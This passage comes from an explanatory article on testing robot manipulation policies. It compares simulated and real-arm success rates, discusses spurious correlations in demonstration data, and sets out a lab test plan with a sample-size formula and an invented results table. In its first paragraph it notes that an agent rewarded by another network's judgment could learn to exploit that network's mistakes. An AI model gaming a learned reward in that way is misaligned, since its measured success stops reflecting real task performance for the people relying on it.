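An image editor added random objects to some starting images. The success rate on the original tasks was 74% without these images in training and 78% with them, with standard errors of 3 and 2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. For new distractors, Sharma and colleagues show example videos but don't give success rates. The large improvements they report on a real robot, such as from 4% to 72% for putting an eggplant in a sink, came from reinforcement learning without added distractors. The reward also depends on another network's judgment, so an agent could learn to exploit that network's mistakes, as with the learned rewards in the last section.

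### Where simulated tests may mislead

Simulation is more useful for ranking policies than for predicting how often they will succeed. Chavan and colleagues repeated their test with mixed competitors on a real UR3e arm, with 20 trials per task. The fuller remedy did better than plain ACT in both settings, but both policies succeeded less often on the real arm. Plain ACT's success rates on the two tasks fell from 39.5% and 14.0% in simulation to zero, and the fuller remedy's fell from 94.5% and 88.5% to 65% and 60%.

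Training in simulation has similar limits. Sharma and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator that contained digital copies of the real test scenes. On the robot, it succeeded in 32% and 40% of trials on two eggplant tasks, compared with 72% and 78% for the policy trained in the video model. The simulator-trained policy did better at closing a drawer, with 74% success compared with 62%. The two kinds of training also used different rewards, so the simulated images may not explain the whole difference.

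Real laboratories contain correlations that a benchmark's designer may not think to include. In one sub-dataset of Open X-Embodiment, Xing and colleagues found that people moving in the background changed the scene at the same times as the task changed. Daylight could have the same effect if an operator records one task in the morning and another in the afternoon. A policy trained on such data could pass every LIBERO-Plus test and still choose the wrong task when asked to do the morning task in the afternoon.

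### A test plan for a lab robot

1. Look for pairings in the demonstrations. List the camera position, background, lighting, time of day and operator for each task. Any of these that nearly always goes with one task is a candidate for a spurious feature.

2. Test the instruction. Put two familiar objects on the table and ask for each in turn from the same starting position. If the arm goes to the same object both times, it isn't using the instruction. Then swap the pairings from step 1, for example by filming the second task with the first task's camera.

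3. Change one factor at a time. Use a new tablecloth, different lighting, unrelated clutter, objects that resemble the target, and two or three camera positions. Test a moved target and a new starting pose of the arm as well, but record them separately, because a good policy has to respond to them.

4. Choose the number of trials from the size of the drop you need to detect. For success rates p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about

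n = 7.84 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials per condition. A drop from 90% to 50% takes about 17 trials, and a drop from 90% to 70% takes about 60. You could screen every factor with 20 trials, then run 60 new ones for any factor that matters to your decision. Mix the conditions in random order, so that a worn gripper or fading daylight doesn't affect only one of them.

5. Use the same starting positions when comparing two policies, and count the cases where only one succeeds. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) does this for 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With one pretrained model, only the new method succeeded in 71 camera tests and only the baseline in 9, which is a clear difference. With another model, the counts were 31 and 28, which could easily be chance.

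6. Record where the arm goes first. Note whether it approaches the requested object, another object, the requested object's usual position, or nothing in particular. Then note whether it grasps the object and whether it places it correctly. Someone who doesn't know which policy is running should score the videos.

The last step separates a missed grasp from a reach toward the wrong object. In this invented example, two changes have the same effect on success:

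| Condition | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Placed it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | 58 of 60 | 55 of 58 | 54 of 55 |
| Similar object added | 30 of 60 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 28 |
| Camera moved | 56 of 60 | 29 of 56 | 27 of 29 |

Success falls from 90% to 45% in both changed conditions. With the similar object, the arm grasps as well as before but often chooses the wrong target. If it approached the similar object in 26 of the other 30 trials, training with look-alikes makes sense. With the moved camera, the arm chooses the right object but misses it nearly half the time, so it probably misjudges the position. Training from more viewpoints or adding a wrist camera would be a better choice in that case. Adding clutter to the training scenes would probably help little.
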